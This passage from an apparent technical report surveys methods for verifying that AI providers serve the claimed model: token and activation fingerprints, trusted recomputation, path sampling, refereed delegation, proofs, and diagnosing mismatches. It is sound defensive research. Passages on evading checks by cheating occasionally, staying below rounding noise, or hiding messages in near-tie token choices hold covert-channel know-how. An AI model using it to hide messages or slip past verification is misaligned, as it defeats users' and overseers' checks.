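Karvonen and colleagues needed only 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. A verifier that can tolerate few false mismatches needs more tokens. When they considered only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Under the same restriction, they could not detect the temperature change at all, even with 10,000 tokens.

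The verifier needs so many tokens because all the evidence comes from the few that differ. Most tokens match whether or not the prover is honest, since the next token is often obvious. Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens match in honest runs, compared with 92–93% when the model has 4-bit weights and 76–85% when the seed is wrong.

The 98% figure doesn't hold for every honest setup. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on about 99.9% of tokens when prover and verifier both used vLLM on an H200, but on only 97% when the prover used an A100 and 95% when it used Hugging Face's software. Large scores also became more common. About one finite score in 100,000 exceeded 4.3 in honest Llama runs on an H200, while about one in 1,000 exceeded 4.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100. Including such runs in the calibration set raises the threshold, which is why the temperature change went undetected.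 With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Which runs count as honest is partly a policy decision. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main analysis because they differed from the reference about as much as the runs with an 8-bit cache did. When the Hugging Face runs were included, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect too.

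How the verifier combines the scores also affects which faults it detects. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the model's two most likely tokens at random. Averaging all the scores failed to reveal this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but using only the highest 0.01% of scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has disclosed a real fault of this kind, which went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A verifier can calculate several averages, each suited to a different kind of deviation, with little extra compute.

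At temperature zero, the noise disappears and the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, comparing their scores with those of local copies in several number formats. Groq's score was close to that of the full-precision copy and Silicon Flow's to that of an 8-bit copy, as the companies' own descriptions suggested. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this audit by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

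### Fingerprinting activations

When two models pick the same token, their activations usually still differ, so activations provide more evidence per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build an activation fingerprint, a short summary that, unlike a hash, changes only slightly when the activations change slightly. Every 32 tokens, the prover records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, which often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

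Sending 128 position-value pairs directly would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic with a fixed modulus. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes including the modulus. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kB.

The verifier passes the prompt and answer through the model once and finds its own 128 largest activations. It evaluates the polynomial at the positions of these activations to recover the prover's values. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models, the verifier accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8.

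Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using another model produced at least 125. TOPLOC classified every case correctly. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the errors in these honest runs, so the absence of false mismatches is weaker evidence than it would be on new data. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and say that minor changes to a prompt or slight retraining are much harder to detect.

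Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, compresses all the activations instead of keeping the largest. Let a be the list of D activations at one token. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P with k rows and D columns, where k is much smaller than D. The prover sends f = Pa, which contains only k numbers. The verifier computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activations â, and the score is the distance

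d = ‖f − f̂‖.

This works because random projections approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). If a and â are close together, f and f̂ will be too, and if a and â are far apart, f and f̂ almost certainly will be. With D = 4,096 and k = 8, the prover sends one number for every 512 it computed.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed 300. It also needed 25–75% less communication than earlier fingerprints for the same accuracy. To detect an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, the prover had to send about 0.3 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.6 with TOPLOC. Different hardware again made the task harder. When the prover ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

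### Text the model processed but did not write

Karvonen and colleagues point out that activation fingerprints show only that a text and a set of activations belong together. A provider could have a small, cheap model write the answer, then run the finished text through the large model once and compute the fingerprints from that pass. The fingerprints would match because the large model did process the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that the fingerprints prove "reconstructability" but not "generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

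A provider that cheats this way could still save a good deal of compute if its small model uses little enough. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider must still run the correct model, and so must do the computation it wanted to avoid. But it needs only a prefill pass, which by their own account often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation.

Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, faced this problem in practice when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model using volunteers' GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the volunteers' machines generated answers for the model's reinforcement learning and the company's own machines checked them. Creating the TOPLOC fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. To catch answers written by a smaller model, the company's machines also checked the probabilities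 that the large model assigned to the chosen tokens. Most of these are close to 1 when the large model wrote the answer, but a second cluster appears near 0 when a smaller model wrote it.

Volunteers might also stop an answer early to save computation, so Jaghouar and colleagues required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end marker, to which the large model had to assign a probability above 0.1. These checks can detect text that is improbable under the large model, but they don't establish that the large model generated every token. A provider that changed a few words to plausible alternatives would probably pass.

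Token-DiFR is stricter because the seed leaves the prover very little choice at each position. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it together with Activation-DiFR when the stakes are high. But a verifier that averages Token-DiFR scores over several thousand tokens can verify a batch of answers but not any single answer in it.

Some honest providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces each one by a rule that leaves the large model's own probabilities unchanged. To check output generated this way, the verifier would need to know the draft model and whether the large model accepted or replaced each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but haven't tested it.

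### Exact hashes for records and a tolerance for recomputation

All the methods in this section so far require the verifier to have the model's weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers of companies that keep their weights secret. AFTUNE runs the recomputation in a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises, so the customer learns the result without seeing the weights. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers.

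1. While the model runs, the provider stores the activations that pass from each block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
2. The customer later chooses a block to check.
3. The trusted environment loads the block's weights and its stored input x and output y. It hashes them and requires an exact match with the earlier hashes.
4. It runs the block on x to get its own output ŷ.
5. It accepts the block if ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ.

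The hashes in step 3 can match exactly because they cover stored data, which doesn't change between readings. Only the recomputation in step 4 introduces rounding differences, so only step 5 needs a tolerance. Each check starts from a stored input, so rounding differences build up over one block instead of the whole model.

For Llama 3.1 8B with blocks of four layers, AFTUNE increased the time per request by 4%, from 341 to 355 milliseconds, and stored 0.84 MB. Checking a block took 12.5 seconds. With single-layer blocks, the time per request increased by 14% and checking a block took 6.3 seconds.

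AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data. A block then covers several layers over several training steps, and the provider also records the weights at the start and end. The trusted environment starts from the recorded weights and recalculates how they should have changed, so it doesn't have to reproduce the entire training run. With AFTUNE, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B took 18–36% longer, and the records for 2,048 training examples took 131–201 GB of storage.

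### Deviations smaller than the noise

A deviation will pass the comparison if it changes the numbers less than rounding does in honest runs. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its output. In bfloat16, many of these changes were about the size of the rounding differences between honest runs, or smaller. In those cases, no threshold could catch the attack without also rejecting many honest runs.

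With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and well below the smallest successful attack. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend 32 bits as the minimum for checking answers. They say standard GPUs support this format, but it takes twice as much memory as bfloat16, a considerable increase for a large model. They also note that a provider would rarely have time to work out such an attack while a customer waits for an answer, but they don't consider this a guarantee.

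Tampering was easier to detect in fine-tuning. An attacker had to change the weights by far more than the rounding differences, even in bfloat16, to plant a backdoor or force a particular wrong answer.

A provider can also stay below the threshold by cheating only occasionally. The AUC figures for Token-DiFR come from batches in which every token had the same deviation. If a provider used 4-bit weights for one request in 20, the average score would rise by only about a twentieth as much, and the verifier would need far more tokens to notice.

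Near-ties leave the prover some freedom even when it runs the right model. In the earlier example, it could send B instead of A on purpose, and the score of 0.1 would look like rounding. A dishonest prover could hide a message in an otherwise normal answer by choosing which token to send at each near-tie. The shared seed keeps such a message short. Karvonen and colleagues found that where honest runs differ at all, typically only two or three tokens are possible.

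## Checking part of a committed computation

Most re-execution checks assume that the verifier has enough hardware to run the large model, but a customer with that hardware would have little need of a provider. AFTUNE is an exception because it recomputes only one block of layers at a time. A recomputed piece can be much smaller than a block, down to a single number inside the network.

The provider commits to the trace, the complete list of activations that the model computes for a request, by sending the Merkle root of these values. The verifier then chooses which values to recompute. In one test with Llama-2-7B, the trace consisted of 192 arrays of 64 by 4,096 numbers, or about 50 million values.

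### Following one path through the network

A node j in a neural network computes its activation from those of the nodes that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i).

Here w_ij is the weight on the connection from node i, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues check this equation at one node in each layer.

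1. After training, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the weights.
2. The provider runs the model on the customer's request and returns the answer with a Merkle root of the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge. It picks a node in the output layer, then one of the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For every node on this path, the provider opens the node's activation, the activations of all the nodes that feed into it, and the weights in between.
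5. The verifier checks these values against the two roots and recomputes each node on the path. It accepts if every result agrees with the claimed activation and the input layer agrees with the request.

The provider has to send the root of the trace before it sees the challenge. Otherwise it could make up values that fit the path.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. The request is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the committed weights give

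h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3,

h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ = 1,

y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 7.

The verifier starts at y, receives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and computes 2·3 + 1 = 7. It then picks a hidden node at random, say h₁, requests that node's inputs, and computes 1 + 2 = 3. Both results match the claimed values.

Suppose a dishonest provider wants to return 9. If it changes only y, the first check fails. If it also commits to h₁ = 4, the first check passes, because 2·4 + 1 = 9. The verifier then detects the error if it moves to h₁, where 1 + 2 is not 4, but not if it moves to h₂, so the provider has an even chance of avoiding detection.

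Anchuri and colleagues check paths, although checking isolated random nodes would be simpler. The models they compared differed mostly in the late layers, so a random node in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the provider can't forge.

### What one path costs and what it misses

The test is much faster than proving the entire run cryptographically. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090, Anchuri and colleagues committed to the Llama-2-7B trace in 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checked a path in 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the entire run, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The path's proof is larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, because it contains the actual activations and weights, which also means that repeated checks gradually reveal the model.

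The price of this speed is a much weaker guarantee. What Anchuri and colleagues can argue for formally is that the test detects a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's genuine trace. The chance that such a provider passes is at most

ε_sep + ε_tst,

where ε_sep is the chance that two models with clearly different outputs nevertheless have similar traces, and ε_tst is the chance that a random path misses a difference between dissimilar traces. Nobody has proved that either number is small. The support comes from experiments, such as a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 sequences, in which the activations differed measurably in every block of layers. The argument also says nothing about a substitute whose outputs are close to the original's, as those of a well-quantised model often are.

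The experiments also measure something different from what the verifier checks. At each node, they compare the genuine model's activation with the value recomputed from the substitute's activations one layer earlier. A verifier doesn't have the genuine activation, so it can only compare the recomputed value with the one the provider claims. The results therefore show that the two models have different traces, but not how large a discrepancy the verifier would see.

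A provider could also forge the trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of constructing false activations, including one that swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match. In millions of sampled paths, none of the attacks on Llama-2-7B came close to the true activations. But these attacks changed many values at once. An attacker would rather change only one because, as in the toy network, checking a single path through a layer with N nodes detects one altered node with a probability of 1/N.

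For a layer of 4,096 nodes, a verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the model. The last layer of a language model is even wider, with one node for each token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama 2). A provider could run the right model, raise the score of one token in the committed trace and return that token. The verifier would notice only if its path happened to start at that token's node. Always starting from the returned token wouldn't solve the problem, because the provider could instead lower the score of the correct token. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

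They argue that a low chance of detection can be enough when a provider cheats routinely and faces a heavy penalty. If each check had a one in 4,096 chance of detecting an altered answer, a provider that altered every answer would pass about 4,000 checks on average before the verifier caught it, which isn't many for a busy service. The test is therefore a reasonable defence against a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but not against one that falsifies a single important answer.

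### Settling a dispute between two provers

A verifier with two provers can find a single wrong value without relying on luck. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described for ordinary computer programs in 2013, a customer gives the same task to two providers. If their results agree, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee, who may be the customer, looks for the first step where the two runs differ. Both providers started that step with the same data and finished it with different data, so at least one made a mistake there. The referee recomputes only that step.

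A binary search quickly finds the first step where the two providers' results differ. Suppose the task has a million steps. The providers agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee asks both for a hash of their data after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

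Anchuri and colleagues apply this search to the nodes of a neural network, listed so that every node comes after the nodes that feed into it. Each entry in a provider's committed list contains an activation and a hash of all the earlier activations. Without that hash, two diverged runs could have the same activation at some node by coincidence, and the search might then end at a node that both providers had computed correctly from different inputs. With the hash, providers who agree on one entry also agree on everything before it. A trace of 50 million activations would take 26 rounds.

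*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends refereed delegation to training, where the data after each step include all the weights and can take up many gigabytes. Verde narrows a dispute in two phases.

1. The providers save checkpoints during training and send the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs. Both providers rerun the stretch of training just before it with more frequent checkpoints, and this continues until the stretch is a single training step.
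2. The providers list every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.

In its first phase, Verde has providers send up to 100 hashes per round, rather than one as in a binary search, because hashes are so short that this is more efficient. With 100 checkpoints at each level, searching a million training steps would take three rounds instead of 20. Using more checkpoints also reduces the recomputation in a dispute but requires more storage. With 20 per level, each provider has to repeat less than 6% of the training run and store a few hundred gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 100, it repeats about 1% but stores a few terabytes.

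A provider can't change its story between the phases, because the hash of each checkpoint is the Merkle root of the list of operations that led to it. What the referee does next depends on how the two entries differ:

- If they name different operations or connections, the referee looks up which one the model's specification requires.
- If they differ in an input, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the agreed starting checkpoint, or looks it up among the outputs of the earlier operation that produced it.
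- If they differ only in the output, the referee recomputes the operation.

Only the last case requires arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The providers' overhead is higher. Two honest providers must get identical bits even on different GPUs, so Verde comes with a library that always adds numbers in the same order. With the library, Llama-8B took 98% longer to answer on an A100, so a customer using two providers pays for roughly four ordinary runs. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, which rules out most large models for now.

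Refereed delegation also works only if at least one provider is honest. If both return the same wrong result, there is no dispute. If they return different wrong results, the referee exposes one provider and accepts the other's result. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude or use the same data centre. Both providers also need the weights, so a company that keeps its model secret would have to share them with a second firm.

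### Proofs that leave nothing to recompute

A verifier can catch the small changes that sampling misses by checking a random combination of all the values. Suppose a server multiplies a weight matrix W by a vector x and returns y. Beforehand, the client has chosen a secret random vector e and computed s = eW. It now checks whether

e · y = s · x.

A single wrong number in y almost always makes this equation fail, and the check needs only two dot products instead of a matrix multiplication. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which clients delegate such multiplications and check the results with stored projections of the weights. For a version of Llama 4 with about 400 GB of weights, the client stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond running the model.

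Cryptographic proofs apply the same principle to a complete run. The prover commits to the trace and proves that all its values satisfy the model's equations. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment to the weights, without recomputing any part of the model. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a large sum, such as the ones that make up a matrix multiplication, without adding it up.

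As a small example, let g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂. The prover claims that the values of g for all four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over x₂ only and sends the polynomial 7x₁ + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 + 9 = 11, and picks a random number for x₁, say 4. The polynomial is then 30, which becomes the new claim.
2. The prover sends g(4, x₂) = 9 + 12x₂. The verifier gets 9 + 21 = 30 and picks x₂ = 5, which gives 69.
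3. The verifier checks that g(4, 5) is 69.

A prover that claimed 12 instead of 11 would have to send a different polynomial in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the random number almost certainly exposes the lie or leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. Real systems calculate modulo a prime and obtain the last value from the commitment. For a sum with n variables and polynomials of degree d, the chance of missing a false claim is at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can pick from. *Sable*, the proof system mentioned earlier, uses about 2^124 values. For a sum of about a billion terms (30 variables) and polynomials of degree 3, the chance is less than one in 10^35, so even a single altered activation has practically no chance of passing.

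A proof is zero-knowledge if it also reveals nothing about the weights or the trace beyond the truth of the claim. In 2024, zkLLM took around 15 minutes to produce such a proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Sable*, published in November 2026, proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself in *Sable*'s own serving program. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more.

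*Sable*'s proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though. Each one reveals a little of the committed data, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could reconstruct all the weights. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are public. FlashProve, which *Sable* describes as a concurrent system from Anthropic, hides the weights. *Maverick* reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 for one token after a 1,024-token prompt. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only that next token, while a *Sable* proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and where the reply stops.

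The times in the table come from different GPUs.

| Method | Model | What the verifier learns about | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random path | Llama-2-7B | One path | About 6 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | No |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
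| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after 1,024 | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | About 21 s | Yes |

An exact proof needs exact arithmetic, so *Sable* replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove answers from unmodified serving software with its usual number formats. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has yet to show that the faster version of the method hides what it should.

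A proof establishes only the statement it was made for. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, study services that use a model to score other models' answers, where a payment may depend on the score. They wrapped an ordinary inference proof for such a service, then substituted details such as the request it belonged to. The proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution, so a provider could attach a genuine proof to the wrong job. Their own system includes the request, the model and the numerical settings in what the verifier checks, and it rejected every substitution they tried. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds, which Liao and colleagues consider suitable for later audits and settling payments.

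## What a mismatch establishes

A mismatch shows that the prover and the verifier did not compute the same function on the same bytes, unless the network corrupted the response. The comparison is symmetrical, so the verifier can't tell from it which side is wrong. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed, when, or whether anyone intended the change.

A failed hash comparison doesn't show how much has changed. If one bit of the weights flips, about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 hash change, and the same happens if the operator replaces the whole model. A comparison within a tolerance does measure the size of the difference, but any useful threshold will reject some honest systems.

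### What can cause a mismatch

| Cause | Example | Would a second check fail too? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An intruder edits some of the weights | Yes, unless the intruder restores them |
| Substitution | A reseller serves a quantised model | Yes, unless the reseller switches back |
| Authorised update | The operator installs a new official release | Yes |
| Encoding or version difference | The two sides hash different file formats | Yes |
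| Numerical noise | The batch size differs between two runs | Sometimes |
| Hardware fault | A defective chip returns wrong values | Sometimes |
| Transmission error | The network corrupts the response | Rarely |
| Stale reference value | The verifier still uses last month's manifest | Yes |
| Faulty verifier | A bug or a bad chip spoils the verifier's own result | Depends on the fault |

Some checks rule out some of these causes. For example, numerical noise can't change the hash of a stored file. An authorised update and a stale reference value may describe the same event, in which case who is at fault depends on whether the operator had to announce the update or the verifier had to check for it.

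A mismatch can come from an error in the verifier, which is easy to overlook. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents SProbe, a system that uses checksums to find errors in a GPU's whole-number matrix multiplications. The paper attributes false alarms in such systems to faults in the checker and to thresholds that have to allow for rounding. SProbe needs no threshold because its arithmetic is exact, but its checker can still fail.

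### How often hardware is to blame

Chips sometimes return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centres that about 1,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that causes it. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms, and they regard these as lower bounds. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

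Defective chips don't fail all the time. Google built checks into thousands of training jobs and found that known defective AI chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and errs at this rate, a one-minute check on eight randomly chosen chips has roughly a one in eight million chance of being corrupted by a hardware error. An operator who blames the hardware for a mismatch in such a short check is therefore claiming that a rare event occurred.

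Hardware errors are more likely to appear in training because it uses so many chips for so long. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At the rate in the previous paragraph, Meta's run would have had about 19 wrong outputs. This estimate is rough because the rate came from another company's chips, but it suggests that some errors may have gone unnoticed. A verifier that reruns a long stretch of training should expect a few mismatches from hardware errors alone.

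Stored files can also become corrupted. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2008 study that recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches across 1.53 million disk drives in 41 months. The drives are old, but an operator who keeps only one copy of a model or log still takes a risk.

### A real fault without a cheater

Karvonen and colleagues begin their case for checking AI services with two incidents. One is the Anthropic fault that put foreign characters into answers, which they describe as a single bug that stopped the model from choosing the most likely token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs and attributes the foreign characters and the missing tokens to different ones:

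- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters.
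- A software change on the same day triggered a fault in the compiler for those chips, which could make the most likely token disappear from the choice.

The compiler fault depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but suspected that the model was affected, so it undid the change there as a precaution.

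A verifier re-executing these requests could have found real errors that made the answers worse, but could not have told from the mismatches whether Anthropic was cutting costs. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the incident contradicts this, but a provider that deliberately lowered quality for those reasons could have produced similar mismatches.

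### When the reference is wrong too

Karvonen and colleagues' other example is Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. The company compared the tool calls made by different providers' copies of the model. In a tool call, the model asks other software to do something, such as run a search. Some providers reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference. These providers may have been saving money by running a quantised model, but an honest provider could have scored even lower.

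vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the published model on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot AI's own service. There were three causes:

- As a security measure, vLLM ignored any setting that the model's prompt template did not explicitly declare. One of these settings marked where the assistant's reply should begin, and without it the model often just continued the user's text.
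- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which the template then inserted into the prompt as stray text.
- vLLM discarded tool calls if their identifiers were not in exactly the right format.

Moonshot AI corrected the first two problems by changing its own published files, so part of the fault lay with the reference. After the corrections, the engineer got about 1,000 successful calls. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the user had not offered in that request. Moonshot AI's service blocks such calls with extra software that vLLM lacked. A provider with an exact copy of the weights could therefore still fail a comparison with the official service.

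Moonshot AI has since released its own set of tests for providers. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other providers'. It warns that trust in open models will collapse if users can't tell a weakness in the model from a mistake in running it.

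### How likely tampering is

Honest faults matter so much because tampering may be rare. Suppose that attackers have tampered with 1 system in 10,000, that every such system fails the check, and that 1 honest check in 1,000 fails too. Among a million systems, the verifier will see 100 mismatches from tampering and about 1,000 from honest systems. The probability that a mismatch means tampering is

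100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The verifier then repeats the check on all 1,100 systems. If the honest failures were independent accidents, only about one of the 1,000 honest systems will fail again, along with all 100 tampered systems. The probability that a system with a second mismatch has been tampered with is therefore 100/101, or about 99%.

Repetition works this well only if honest failures don't persist. An honest system with the wrong version of the model will fail every time, however many nonces the verifier sends. The table uses the same million systems to show how quickly persistent causes weaken the evidence.

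| Share of honest failures that persist | Tampering after one mismatch | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 9% | 17% | 17% |
| All | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Even if only one honest failure in ten persists, the probability levels off at 50%. A third check adds almost nothing, because the earlier checks have already ruled out accidental failures and only persistent causes remain. To learn more, the verifier has to look for those causes directly.

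The probability that a mismatch indicates tampering also depends on how often the check detects tampering and how common tampering is. If the check detected only one tampered system in five, only 2% of first mismatches would come from tampering. A tampering rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be far too low for some operators. Nearly half of the shadow API endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed. If a third of such resellers substituted models, a single mismatch from a check with the same false-mismatch rate would have a 99.8% probability of coming from substitution. A mismatch can therefore justify cancelling a contract with an unknown reseller, even though the same result would justify only a phone call to a provider with a good record.

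### Missing records, failed re-execution and disagreeing verifiers

In Cankaya's proposal for checking AI agreements between states, the prover commits to records of its work and must later produce the ones the verifier selects. An audit can go wrong in three ways, and Cankaya treats only one as an outright failure by the prover.

**The record is missing or doesn't match its hash.** This is the strongest evidence against the prover. The data were fixed when the hash was made, so rounding, batch sizes and software versions can't explain a mismatch, and anyone can repeat the calculation in moments. The prover also can't easily claim that the original hash was wrong, because in this design it recomputes every hash from its own copy when the hash is made. The main innocent explanation left is that the prover lost or damaged the data, and it can make that very unlikely by keeping several copies.

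Even so, the verifier can't tell from the failure what the missing record contained. A prover with something to hide might rather lose a record than hand it over, which is a good reason to treat missing data as a failure whatever the excuse.

If the record is intact but re-execution gives a different output, the prover may have run something other than what it claimed, or it may have recorded the wrong batch size or software version. A technical fault on either side could also cause the mismatch. Cankaya therefore calls for an investigation instead of a verdict.

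**The verifiers disagree with each other.** If several machines run the same audit and get different results, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to examine those machines before accusing the prover. Cankaya's design holds back the result and starts an investigation. A dishonest verifier that has seen the prover's secrets could also leak one bit each time by failing on purpose to signal "yes" and working normally to signal "no". To guard against this, both sides agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

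### An order for the investigation

Before the verifier investigates, the prover should preserve its logs and commit to a hash of everything now on the machine. Otherwise a dishonest operator could put the original model back during the investigation. The verifier can then start with quick tests that reveal little about the prover's business and move on to slower, more intrusive ones only if necessary.

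1. **Repeat the check with a new nonce.** This should use the same machine, because a defective chip may fail again while another chip would hide the problem. For re-execution, the verifier reruns the same request. A pass makes a transmission error or a passing fault more likely, but it doesn't clear the prover, who may have restored the correct weights in the meantime.

2. **Check the versions.** The two sides compare file formats, software, settings and the date of the reference value. With a hash of the weights, the verifier can do more than ask. It can take the original nonce and compute the response that last month's release would have given, then do the same for the newest release and the official low-precision one. If one of these values matches the prover's response, the verifier knows exactly which bytes the prover hashed, and only needs to decide whether the prover was allowed to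 use them.

3. **Use a second verifier.** It should have different hardware and software, since two copies of one program will share its bugs. If it agrees with the prover, the original verifier is the likely culprit.

4. **Locate the difference.** Separate fingerprints can show whether the weights, the tokenizer or the system prompt changed, and a search through a Merkle tree or a committed trace can narrow it down much further.

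5. **Inspect the machine and its records.** Inspectors may have to read private logs, interview staff or remove a chip for testing.

The engineer who investigated Kimi K2 located the main fault with a simple version of step 4. The engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM used the template. For training, Meta uses a binary search over the hardware, in which engineers repeat a few training steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they find a small group that still fails. Meta warns that this depends on reproducing the error, which may appear only with certain data or at a certain temperature.

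The pattern of wrong values can provide another clue to the cause of a mismatch. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines about 25,000 cases of silent corruption from simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. Just over half of the wrong values were zeros, and only about 1% were infinities or invalid numbers, which software can easily spot. The errors often appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 positions, because a GPU handles data in groups. Quantisation would instead change nearly all the weights slightly. But the simulation covered only one type of defect, and a cheater could imitate the pattern.

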